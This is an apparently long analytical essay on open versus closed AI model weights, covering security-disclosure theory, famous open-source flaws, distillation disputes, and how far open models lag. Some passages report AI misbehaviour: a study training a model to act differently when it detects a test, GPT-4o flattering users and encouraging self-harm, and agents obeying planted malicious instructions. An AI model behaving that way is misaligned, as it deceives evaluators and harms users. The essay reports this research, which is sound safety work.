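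Cryptographers had a related idea much earlier. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson traces the debate to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who pointed out in the nineteenth century that one should assume the enemy knows one's cipher system. Security then depends only on the key, which an army can change after a leak far more easily than it can replace the system. Kerckhoffs's principle is more modest than Raymond's slogan, because it requires only that a good system remain secure after publication, whereas Raymond thought publication would improve it.

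### Anderson's argument that openness makes no difference

Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under the standard assumptions about how software becomes reliable, access to source code helps people who fix security holes as much as it helps people who exploit them.

Each bug in a large program has some rate ε at which it turns up per hour of testing. Testers find the common bugs early and fix them, while a bug with rate ε survives *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−ε*t*). Over the range that matters in practice, the density of bugs at rate ε is about *K*/ε, so a program has roughly as many bugs that turn up once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours as bugs that turn up once in 10,000 to 100,000. To get the rate at which the program still fails, multiply each bug's rate by its chance of survival and add up the results:

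∫ ε · (*K*/ε) · e^(−ε*t*) dε ≈ *K*/*t*

Here *K* reflects the quality of the original code, and a lower *K* means better code. Doubling the testing time only halves the failure rate, which fits the slow progress engineers see in practice.

An attacker is in effect another tester, one who hopes to hit a failure that lets them in. *K*/*t* is therefore also the rate at which an attacker's searching succeeds. Now suppose the vendor hides the source code, so that every bug takes λ times as long to find. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software.) The attacker's success rate becomes

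if only attackers lack the source: (1/λ) · *K*/*t*

if testers lack it too: (1/λ) · *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*

In the second case the testers have done only 1/λ as much effective testing, so they have left more bugs for the attacker to find, and the two effects cancel.

A vendor would prefer the first case, and might try to get it by giving the source code to its own staff while everyone else tests without it. If the staff test for *s* hours and outsiders for *t*, the same assumptions give a rate of *K*/(λ*s* + *t*). Anderson thinks the outsiders' contribution soon outweighs the staff's for a large commercial product, which might have dozens of staff testers and tens of thousands of customers trying an early version. With 30 staff, 30,000 customers, equal hours each and λ as high as 100, the staff contribute only a tenth as much as the customers.

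Anderson called this a result about an ideal world. In a later chapter, he lists the assumptions behind it: there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent of one another, people find them at random, and someone fixes each bug as soon as it is found. When one of these assumptions fails, either side may gain.

Vendors and customers often fail to fix bugs promptly. IBM used to repair mainframe bugs the eighth time someone reported them, and customers often delay installing updates that might break something else. Bug discoveries are also not always independent of each other. For about 20 years, few outsiders looked at the obscure processors that protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

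Even random searching can favour the attacker if a program has many rare bugs. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours. An attacker needs about a thousand hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, but has only a 0.1% chance of finding the one the attacker uses.

The most important condition for open-source software is that people actually test it, because *t* counts only the testing they do. Anderson doubted that volunteers would give a boring piece of code, such as the Linux software that runs smartcard readers, as much attention as an enemy government might.

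Anderson's symmetry also covers only how often attacks succeed. *Increased security through open source* (2008), which firmly supports openness, defines risk as the likelihood of a successful attack combined with the damage it does. By that definition, if a system becomes capable of more damage, the risk rises even when the symmetry holds exactly.

### What attackers don't already know

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, started from two slogans that can't both be right in general. Programmers like to repeat that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers learn that loose lips sink ships. He proposed asking two questions about any disclosure: how much does it help attackers, and how much does it help defenders? Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his 2004 article, which names the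 four possible combinations:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Swire thought secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden minefield is most useful against soldiers who have never crossed it. But an attacker can buy a copy of mass-market software and try to break it a thousand times, learning from each failure, so hiding the design achieves much less. Disclosure also helps more when a system has many scattered users and nobody can order them to improve their defences. The maker of a popular software library often doesn't know who uses it, so it can't send every user a secret instruction the way an army can with its bases.

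The table is harder to fill in for a real case. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, praises the model but calls it "semi-mathematical", because it ranks effects as high or low without numbers.

Later evidence suggests that disclosure can help attackers quite a lot. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more potential targets. The paper covers known flaws, and publishing those helps an attacker more than publishing source code that might contain some. Its findings still fit a worry that Anderson takes from the security researcher Eric Rescorla, that fixing one hole among many hardly makes updated copies of the software safer, but announcing it makes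 copies that nobody has updated trivial to attack.

### Three flaws in code that anyone could read

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a free library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending a short message, stating its length, and asking for the message back. A graduate student wrote this feature as a volunteer in 2011 and forgot to check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was stored next to them in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords.

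The flawed version of OpenSSL came out in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the mistake two years later, around 21 March 2014, and the security company Codenomicon found it independently within days of his report. Both looked for security holes as part of their work. But according to Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, thousands of large companies used the code for free and none of them reviewed it after its release. Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation told Communications of the ACM that visible code doesn't help if nobody has the "time/inclination/motivation to actually look at it". His foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and got most of its income from consulting.

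Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, went unreported for longer. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events. In 2013 its volunteer developers added a feature that let a recorded message contain an instruction to look something up elsewhere. If an attacker got a server to record the right line of text, for instance by typing it into a chat window, the server would fetch and run the attacker's program. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the flaw in November 2021, eight years later. Researchers had described this type of attack at the Black Hat security conference in 2016, so for five years anyone who knew their work could have found the flaw by reading the code. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board predicted in July 2022 that vulnerable copies would stay in use for a decade or longer.

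The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, was deliberate. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the tools for years when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful fixes in 2021. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow, and he eventually shared control of the project. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with the hidden backdoor, which would have let whoever held a particular secret key run commands on affected servers.

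Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, caught the attack after about five weeks, before it reached most working systems. He noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should, and he traced the delay to XZ, which he hadn't been reviewing. A careful reader of the project's public code might well have missed the attack, because Jia Tan had hidden the harmful part inside files that looked like test data and had put the script that activated it only in the packaged download. Openness gave a stranger a way to take over the project, but it also let an engineer at an unrelated company trace the delay to its source.

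These cases are a biased sample, since flaws that are caught quickly don't become famous. Closed software has also had comparable flaws, such as the one behind the 2017 WannaCry attack, which affected versions of Windows going back to 2001. But the cases are evidence that publishing code isn't enough to get people to read it. Money helped after Heartbleed, when 17 companies each pledged $100,000 a year for at least three years to OpenSSL and two similar projects, though the code had always been public and they could have funded it earlier.

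### How models differ from code

A programmer who suspects a flaw in Log4j can read the lines that handle recorded messages, but the weights of Kimi K3 have no equivalent lines for medical questions. The model's answers come from an enormous number of multiplications involving numbers throughout the file, and researchers can so far interpret only parts of that process. Raymond's other mechanism, in which many people use a system and notice odd behaviour, works for open models, but it also works for closed ones, since anyone with an account can try them.

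Flaws are harder to fix in open models than in closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated the closed GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not do this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month. The developer of an open model can publish a better version, but Tse and colleagues note that this helps only if the people who built on the old version switch to the new one.

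Many users will install a corrected version if the flaw hurts them. A hospital whose model invents drug doses wants the correction as much as a bank wanted the update to Log4j. Someone who uses a model to commit fraud doesn't want its safeguards repaired and will keep the old copy. In Anderson's formula, *t* stops growing for that copy on the day of release, so anything outsiders discover later may protect only the next model. Swire's conditions aren't met either, because open-source disclosure is supposed to spread better defences to other users, and here some of those users are the attackers.

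Anderson also assumed that secrecy slows both sides by the same factor, λ, and there is little reason to expect that for AI. If keeping the weights private slows attackers by a factor α and safety testers by a factor δ, the attackers' success rate becomes (δ/α)·*K*/*t*, so secrecy helps when α is larger than δ. Attackers gain a lot from downloading the weights, because they can practise unobserved as often as they like and can alter the model. Testers gain as well, but nobody has measured either factor.

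Closed developers may also do better than Anderson's software vendor did, because their own staff can test with full access to the weights and do much of the specialised safety testing. That would make λ*s* large compared with *t*. But the public has to trust these developers to act on what their staff find, whereas an outsider with a copy of the weights can publish a flaw without asking anyone. Anderson's team knew security vendors that kept quiet about bugs until television coverage forced them to act. His team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine months arguing internally about which department was to blame.

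### What researchers can do only with the weights

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported tests of several DeepSeek models. It had downloaded the models and run them on its own machines, so DeepSeek could not watch the tests or adjust the models for them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Some readers may distrust this result because the US government competes with China, but anyone can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat that half of the test.

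Repeating an experiment is harder with a closed model, because its developer may change or withdraw it first. Some research can't start without the weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model produces its answers, need to see the activity inside it while it runs, which an ordinary paid interface doesn't show.

One such experiment concerns safety testing. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during the test. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, studied whether testers could prevent this. They used an open-weight Nvidia model with 49 billion weights. As a harmless stand-in for bad behaviour, they looked at whether the model adds "type hints" (notes about what kind of data each variable holds) to its code.

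1. They trained the model on documents describing it as a system that writes type hints during tests but not in normal use, and that recognises a particular cue as the sign of a test. Further training reinforced the habit.
2. They went back to the original model, before this training, and worked out a pattern in its internal activity that distinguished tests from normal use.
3. They used that pattern to shift the trained model's activity towards normal use while it answered.

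With the shift in place, the model wrote code as though it were in normal use, even when the cue indicated a test. A tester with only a chat window could not have done any of this. The main limitation is that the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder to switch off.

### Why the weights are not enough

In the Stanford HAI piece, Landay says that without the training data, people outside the company cannot, for example, study how that data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or properly audit how fairly the model represents different groups. They can only guess from how the finished system behaves. He wants the data released, or at least described thoroughly enough for outsiders to audit.

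Safety researchers disagree about how much developers can make a model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. Casper and colleagues report that some experiments of this kind greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, while one on gpt-oss had little effect. The results may depend on how the developers carried out the removal. The documents that accompany models often don't state how much data the developers removed or how much computing they used to do it, so outside researchers can't settle the question just by downloading the models.

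Fully open models such as OLMo and K2-Horizon avoid this problem. Researchers can search the models' training data for the source of a behaviour and use the saved checkpoints to see when it first appeared. Much of the scientific case for openness therefore supports fully open releases, which Moonshot and Amazon have not made.

### Whether research on trailing models still helps

Because open-weight models trail the best closed ones, safety researchers outside the leading companies mostly study systems that are slightly out of date. How much this matters depends on what they are looking for.

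Inspection methods developed on older open models seem to remain useful as models improve. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that they could change GPT-2's output by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity, an early form of the technique that Hua and colleagues used. GPT-2, which OpenAI had once hesitated to publish, was by then four years old and very weak by the standards of the day. In 2025 Anthropic used a similar technique to check a much stronger closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before release. When its staff suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests.

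Findings about behaviour are less likely than methods to carry over from older models to newer ones. GPT-2 couldn't have recognised a safety test, so nobody could have used it to study models that do. Methods sometimes need adjusting too. In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire found that some ways of steering ordinary chat models didn't work on DeepSeek's R1 until R1 had begun its written reasoning. Casper and colleagues cite that work as an example of the near-frontier safety research that R1's release made possible. A researcher with only older open models would probably not have discovered the difference.

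A gap of a few months is tolerable if models improve gradually and problems found in today's open model are still present in the next closed one. The gap matters more if progress speeds up, because models then change more in the same number of months, and the leading developers may have made their most important decisions before outsiders have anything comparable to study. As with OpenSSL, outsiders need resources as well as permission to inspect a system, and the size of the models reduces the number of people who have them. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few university groups have the hardware to run it, let alone to record and alter its internal activity.

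A closed company can also provide some of this benefit without publishing anything, by letting selected outsiders work with its weights on its own machines. They would study the leading model itself, and the company could still fix or withdraw it afterwards. But the company would also choose who got access, and might choose what they could publish. In terms of *B*(*c*), the research value of a release is only what it adds to this kind of access and to the open models researchers already have. That value should be greatest for the first open model to reach a new level of ability, because researchers can't use earlier open models to answer the same questions. For the same reason, attackers also gain the most from such a model beyond what they could already get elsewhere.

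## What closed companies keep, and how far behind open models are

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away the finished product but keeps much of what it learned while making it. A closed company keeps both. How long this protects the company depends on whether others can buy the knowledge, rebuild it, or work it out from the product. The answer differs for knowledge of how to train a model, what users do with it, and the private business of the firms that use it.

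### Knowing how to train a model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. In post-training, it learns to do useful work.

The raw training text is not much of a secret. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, notes that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so Chinese and American companies largely pre-train on the same, mostly Western, internet. Companies keep their methods of filtering that text secret, but an open project can start from OLMo or K2-Horizon, whose developers published their filtered data.

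Post-training is harder to copy, and it now takes most of the computing. Qian cites an estimate that it grew from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training shrank from 67% to 7%. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A developer needs thousands of tasks, each with a working environment, such as a copy of an accounting system, and a reliable way to score the result. Specialist suppliers sell these tasks, and according to Qian, Chinese laboratories buy them.

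An open developer can make a lot of progress by giving an existing model more reinforcement learning. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as K3 with substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro about three months after K3.

Failed experiments are the hardest part for a rival to learn about. A finished model doesn't show which methods didn't work, so a rival has to repeat the failures or hire somebody who remembers them. Chinese companies struggle to hire such people. Qian puts salaries at Chinese companies at roughly an eighth of those in American laboratories, and reports that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

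Successful ideas spread more easily. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, in which one leading company makes an advance and the others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the first closed model. The pattern rests on only three data points, and the team chose the tests partly by personal taste. Still, it suggests that a training secret gives a company little more than a temporary lead.

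### What users teach a developer

A company with millions of customers can see where its model fails. When a programmer rejects a change or rewords an instruction, the company learns something it couldn't learn from a public test. Agent Arena, a public ranking of models that carry out long tasks, uses similar records. According to IT之家, its operators look through real sessions for confirmations, complaints, corrections and failed commands instead of asking users to vote, and they had more than 17,500 sessions for K3.1 Pro. A company that runs a popular coding tool can collect far more, within whatever limits it has promised its customers.

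Open-weight developers lose some of this information by publishing, because a bank that runs a model on its own machines sends no data back. They can recover some of it through their own services, such as Moonshot's app and paid interface, or by collecting conversations from volunteers. In 2024, researchers at Ai2 published a million conversations gathered by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their chats. A company with many users but no model can also start from someone else's weights. Anysphere, which already had Cursor's customers, was well placed to do this when it built on Kimi K2.5.

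### What a business knows about itself

Neither OpenAI nor Moonshot has access to most hospitals' patient records or most insurers' methods for settling disputed claims. An open project can't infer this information from any model, and the hospitals and insurers seldom sell it. If training on private records gave a model a lasting edge, the organizations with the best records would end up with the best models in their fields.

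Bloomberg, the financial data company, tried this in 2023. Its researchers trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, on general text and 363 billion tokens of financial documents that the company had gathered over some 40 years. BloombergGPT beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg's paper came out. When Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two models later that year, GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tasks, though BloombergGPT kept a small lead at picking out the names of people and companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is on the order of a hundred times as many as BloombergGPT would have needed, given its size and the amount of text it was trained on.

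The test wasn't perfect, because much of the archive was news and company filings that other developers could also find on the web. But general models have kept improving at finance since then. PYMNTS, a payments news service, reports that K3.1 Pro scored 58.6 on a financial research benchmark, while OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 45.0. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro, at 60.8, and none of the three is a specialist finance model.

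Training on an archive therefore seems to give an advantage that a larger general model can quickly erase. The records stay useful longer as a source for models to consult, because a model of any size needs access to a client's contract to answer questions about what it says.

Open weights help a firm do this without handing the records to a supplier. It can download a model, let it search the firm's documents before each answer, and fine-tune it on examples of past work, all on machines the firm controls. When a better model appears, the firm can reuse the same documents and examples. Microsoft adds in its letter that firms can own the specialised abilities they build up this way. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also lists private hosting as a benefit in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For example, PYMNTS reports that Nvidia's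 Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe turns call recordings in 40 languages into text on a single graphics card, so a bank can keep its customers' recordings in-house.

The advantage is smaller for a firm that rents an open model from a host, because the host handles the firm's data. Closed suppliers also commonly promise not to train on business customers' data. Many firms will find that promise good enough, but a firm that fears its supplier may become a competitor has a reason to want the weights.

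### Learning from a rival's answers

Some of what a closed company knows about training shows in everything its model writes, and distillation is a way of collecting it. A developer who wants to improve a coding model (the student) with the help of a stronger closed one (the teacher) could proceed like this:

1. Write many thousands of coding problems, or have a program generate them.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, including its written reasoning if the company shows it.
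3. Throw away the bad answers, for instance by running the code.
4. Fine-tune the student on the rest, so that it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

In the last step, training lowers the sum

−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the problem, *y*ₜ is the teacher's *t*-th token, and *p* is the probability that the student gives to that token after the problem and the earlier tokens. A student that was already certain of every token would have a sum of zero. The teacher can also help without supplying answers, by grading the student's attempts or inventing tasks for reinforcement learning.

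DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a good experiment on copying a stronger model. Its researchers fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. The fine-tuned model solved 73% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition for schools, compared with 80% for R1. When the researchers instead gave the original Alibaba model a long course of reinforcement learning, it solved only 47%. Copying was cheaper and worked better, but it required R1 to be trained first.

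In distillation, the student model learns only from the teacher's outputs. Its developer doesn't get the teacher's weights, training tasks, or the results of failed experiments, so it is not much better placed to invent the next advance. The student also misses abilities that nobody thought to ask about and those the teacher refuses to demonstrate. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at the hardest hacking tasks. This is plausible if Moonshot relied on closed models that decline such requests, but having fewer suitable training tasks could also explain the weakness. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei writes that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not level with them.

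### The February allegations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers went through resellers who spread the traffic over networks of false accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once, and replaced each account that Anthropic closed.

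According to Anthropic, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges and targeted coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot had over 3.4 million exchanges, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had about 150,000, less than 1% of the total. In some of these, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and in others it asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders.

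Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is detailed enough to take seriously, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. The counts also don't measure how much Claude's answers improved the rival models. If the figures are right, DeepSeek took fewer examples from Claude than its own researchers used in the R1 experiment, so Claude's answers can hardly account for most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

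The accused laboratories' side is much less detailed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny owing their progress to distillation, but does not give their reasons. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge about OpenAI in September 2025, when *Nature* published its work on R1. Its researchers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages they had used for pre-training contained text from those models.

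Microsoft's letter defends distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models, and as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic doesn't dispute that, since it says the leading companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, places the dispute in a longer debate over when standard practice becomes fraud. The false accounts seem the clearest wrong here, because the same 13 million exchanges would have been ordinary business if Anthropic had agreed to them. It is harder to call Claude's answers stolen property, because Anthropic trained Claude on other people's writing and in 2025 agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

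US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that carry out covert distillation on an industrial scale, according to TechRadar.

### Measuring the lag

One way to find out how much all this secret knowledge is worth is to see how long open models take to catch up. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, which puts models from different years on one scale. The lag of an open model *m* on day *t* is

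lag(*m*, *t*) = *t* − (the first day a public closed model scored at least as high as *m*)

For Kimi K3.1 Pro the calculation goes like this:

1. K3.1 Pro scored 337.
2. The first public closed model to score that much was Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026.
3. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days.
4. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open model. Another 29 days had passed, so the lag was 93 days.

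K3.1 Pro did not change in those 29 days. The lag of the best open model grows by a day every day and drops only when somebody publishes a better open model, so a release-day measurement always makes the model look closer to the closed ones than it will later. Raschka's other release-day figures show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

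A lag in days also doesn't measure the gap in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) also uses this kind of method, but warns that it compares an open model with an older closed one, while the best closed model may be well ahead of both. When K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had already reached 368, and nobody could know when an open model would match that.

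Other groups measured different things. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index and averages the lag over several months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used tests from five fields to place DeepSeek V4 Pro among older American models. AISI compared hacking skills. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware, the Firefox developer Mozilla used data on how long a task can take a person before models start to fail at it.

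| Source of the estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
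| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Chinese models, a forecast | Up to 9 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months |

The nine-month figure shouldn't be grouped with the others, because it is a guess about what may happen if chips become scarcer and distillation harder. Tom's Hardware supports it with Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months. It presents that figure as a general gap in intelligence, but Epoch AI measured only hacking.

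### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. On CAISI's, it was eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one of the public tests, so there is no sign that DeepSeek made its numbers up. V4 Pro did well on well-known math and science tests but poorly on less familiar tests, such as a private programming test where it scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

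CAISI turns these results into one number by treating models like pupils sitting an exam. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

and a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points mean three times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as good.

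Public tests probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, because developers can train for the tests. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in November to stop developers from training for most of its questions. In late October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the old index. Tom's Hardware reported that K3.1 Pro scored 47 points on the rebuilt index and Fable 5.2 scored 65, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. New closed models also account for some of the change in K3.1 Pro's relative position.

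How Kimi K3 compared with the best American models at its debut in July depended on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat them at building web pages, in a ranking based on users' votes. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The strongest American models ran their own code on the target for an average of 20 flaws, while K3 did so for none.

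Distillation may partly explain this unevenness, since a laboratory can collect many good web pages from a closed model but few working attacks. Developers also sometimes create a lag on purpose. Metro Libre gives Moonshot's own figures for K3.1 Pro on an internal hacking test, where the published version solved 81% of the problems and an unrestricted version solved 90.5%.

Even a good general index can't measure the lag to the month. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, the top open model of the spring, a score of 151.6, with a margin of error from 148 to 159. That range is wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models, and it includes the scores of both OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and its GPT-5.5, which came out five months apart. Comparing two models may partly cancel the errors, so it is much more certain that open models lag than how long the lag is.

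All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. As Raschka says, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, an open model with a measured lag of three months is six months behind what the company's own researchers use. Moonshot also had K3.1 Pro before it published the weights, but its head start over the public seems to have been shorter, since it was selling access by 23 October.

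A reasonable estimate of the best open model's lag behind closed models at the end of 2026 is three to five months in general ability, and six to eight months in hacking and on tests that developers haven't seen.

### How close open models are to skilled human work

Open models that are three months behind could be trailing closed models with the skill of a novice or of an expert. The most useful evidence comes from long tasks that would take a skilled person days.

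One of these is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, from June, reached step 11. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps and completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. The network had no defenders or alarms, so real companies would be harder to attack.

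Google's Android Bench tests models on building and converting phone apps. IT之家's *谷歌更新安卓 AI 开发基准榜单* reports that K3.1 Pro passed 24% of the benchmark's 30 long tasks, although it completed 82% of the work on average. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a professional, but someone who could finish the remaining work might find the model very helpful. Closed models were hardly better. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra passed 28.7%, and GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did worse than K3.1 Pro.

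The results are mixed in a longer list of scores that appears to come from Moonshot itself. The right-hand column gives the best score among Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, where the list includes one.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey Legal Agent | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 (financial documents) | 64.4 | 62.2 |
| SWE Marathon (programming) | 51.7 | 46.3 |
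| APEX-Agents | 69.4 | 73.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 38.1 | 68.1 |
| Program Bench | 31.5 | 65.0 |

K3.1 Pro matches closed models on some office and programming work but scores about half as high elsewhere. Agent Arena, which Moonshot doesn't run, ranks it first among open models and thirteenth overall.

The best open models haven't reached near-human capability yet. They can attempt nearly all of a skilled person's computer work but finish only some of it. The closed models on these tests fall short too, so if the lag stays close to its present length, open models could reach near-human capability within a year of the first closed model to do so.

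### Chips, copying and AI that does AI research

The lag may grow, because most of the best open models come from China, where developers are short of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its rough estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released almost six months earlier, is eleven times higher. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling, because he thinks China makes too few chips of its own to build better models than America's.

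In the autumn of 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened chip controls by restricting Chinese laboratories' use of rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, says that Z.ai has delayed releases as a result. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. China could make up for slower chips by using more of them, and it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that power doesn't help much when chips and memory are in short supply.

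Chips can't be the whole explanation. Amazon makes its own AI chips and runs one of the world's largest clouds, yet Ergo was still 175 days behind when it came out, and Moonshot did better with less computing power. So training expertise must matter a good deal, and perhaps willingness to distil from the leading models does too. Chip controls on China would therefore not keep open models everywhere permanently behind. An American company with enough chips and experience could close much of the gap by publishing a model that it now sells.

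Closed companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic now looks for the repetitive patterns of large-scale copying, checks the accounts that resellers most often abuse, and shares what it finds with other companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival without making them worse for customers. Several companies hide their models' reasoning, so a distiller has to guess at it. A determined laboratory can probably still gather a few hundred thousand good answers, and the R1 experiment suggests that this is enough to matter. Anthropic described its latest defences only in October, after Moonshot had finished training K3.1 Pro, so that model's short lag doesn't prove that the defences fail. Models from the first half of 2027 will be a fairer test.

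The third pressure could become the strongest. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company made this estimate itself, with its own models as raters, and leading a piece of work isn't the same as speeding it up. Suppose Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before. Research would then go at most

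1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The real gain could be lower, because people still have to supervise, or higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. As the share rises the limit rises steeply, to twice the speed at 50% and ten times at 90%.

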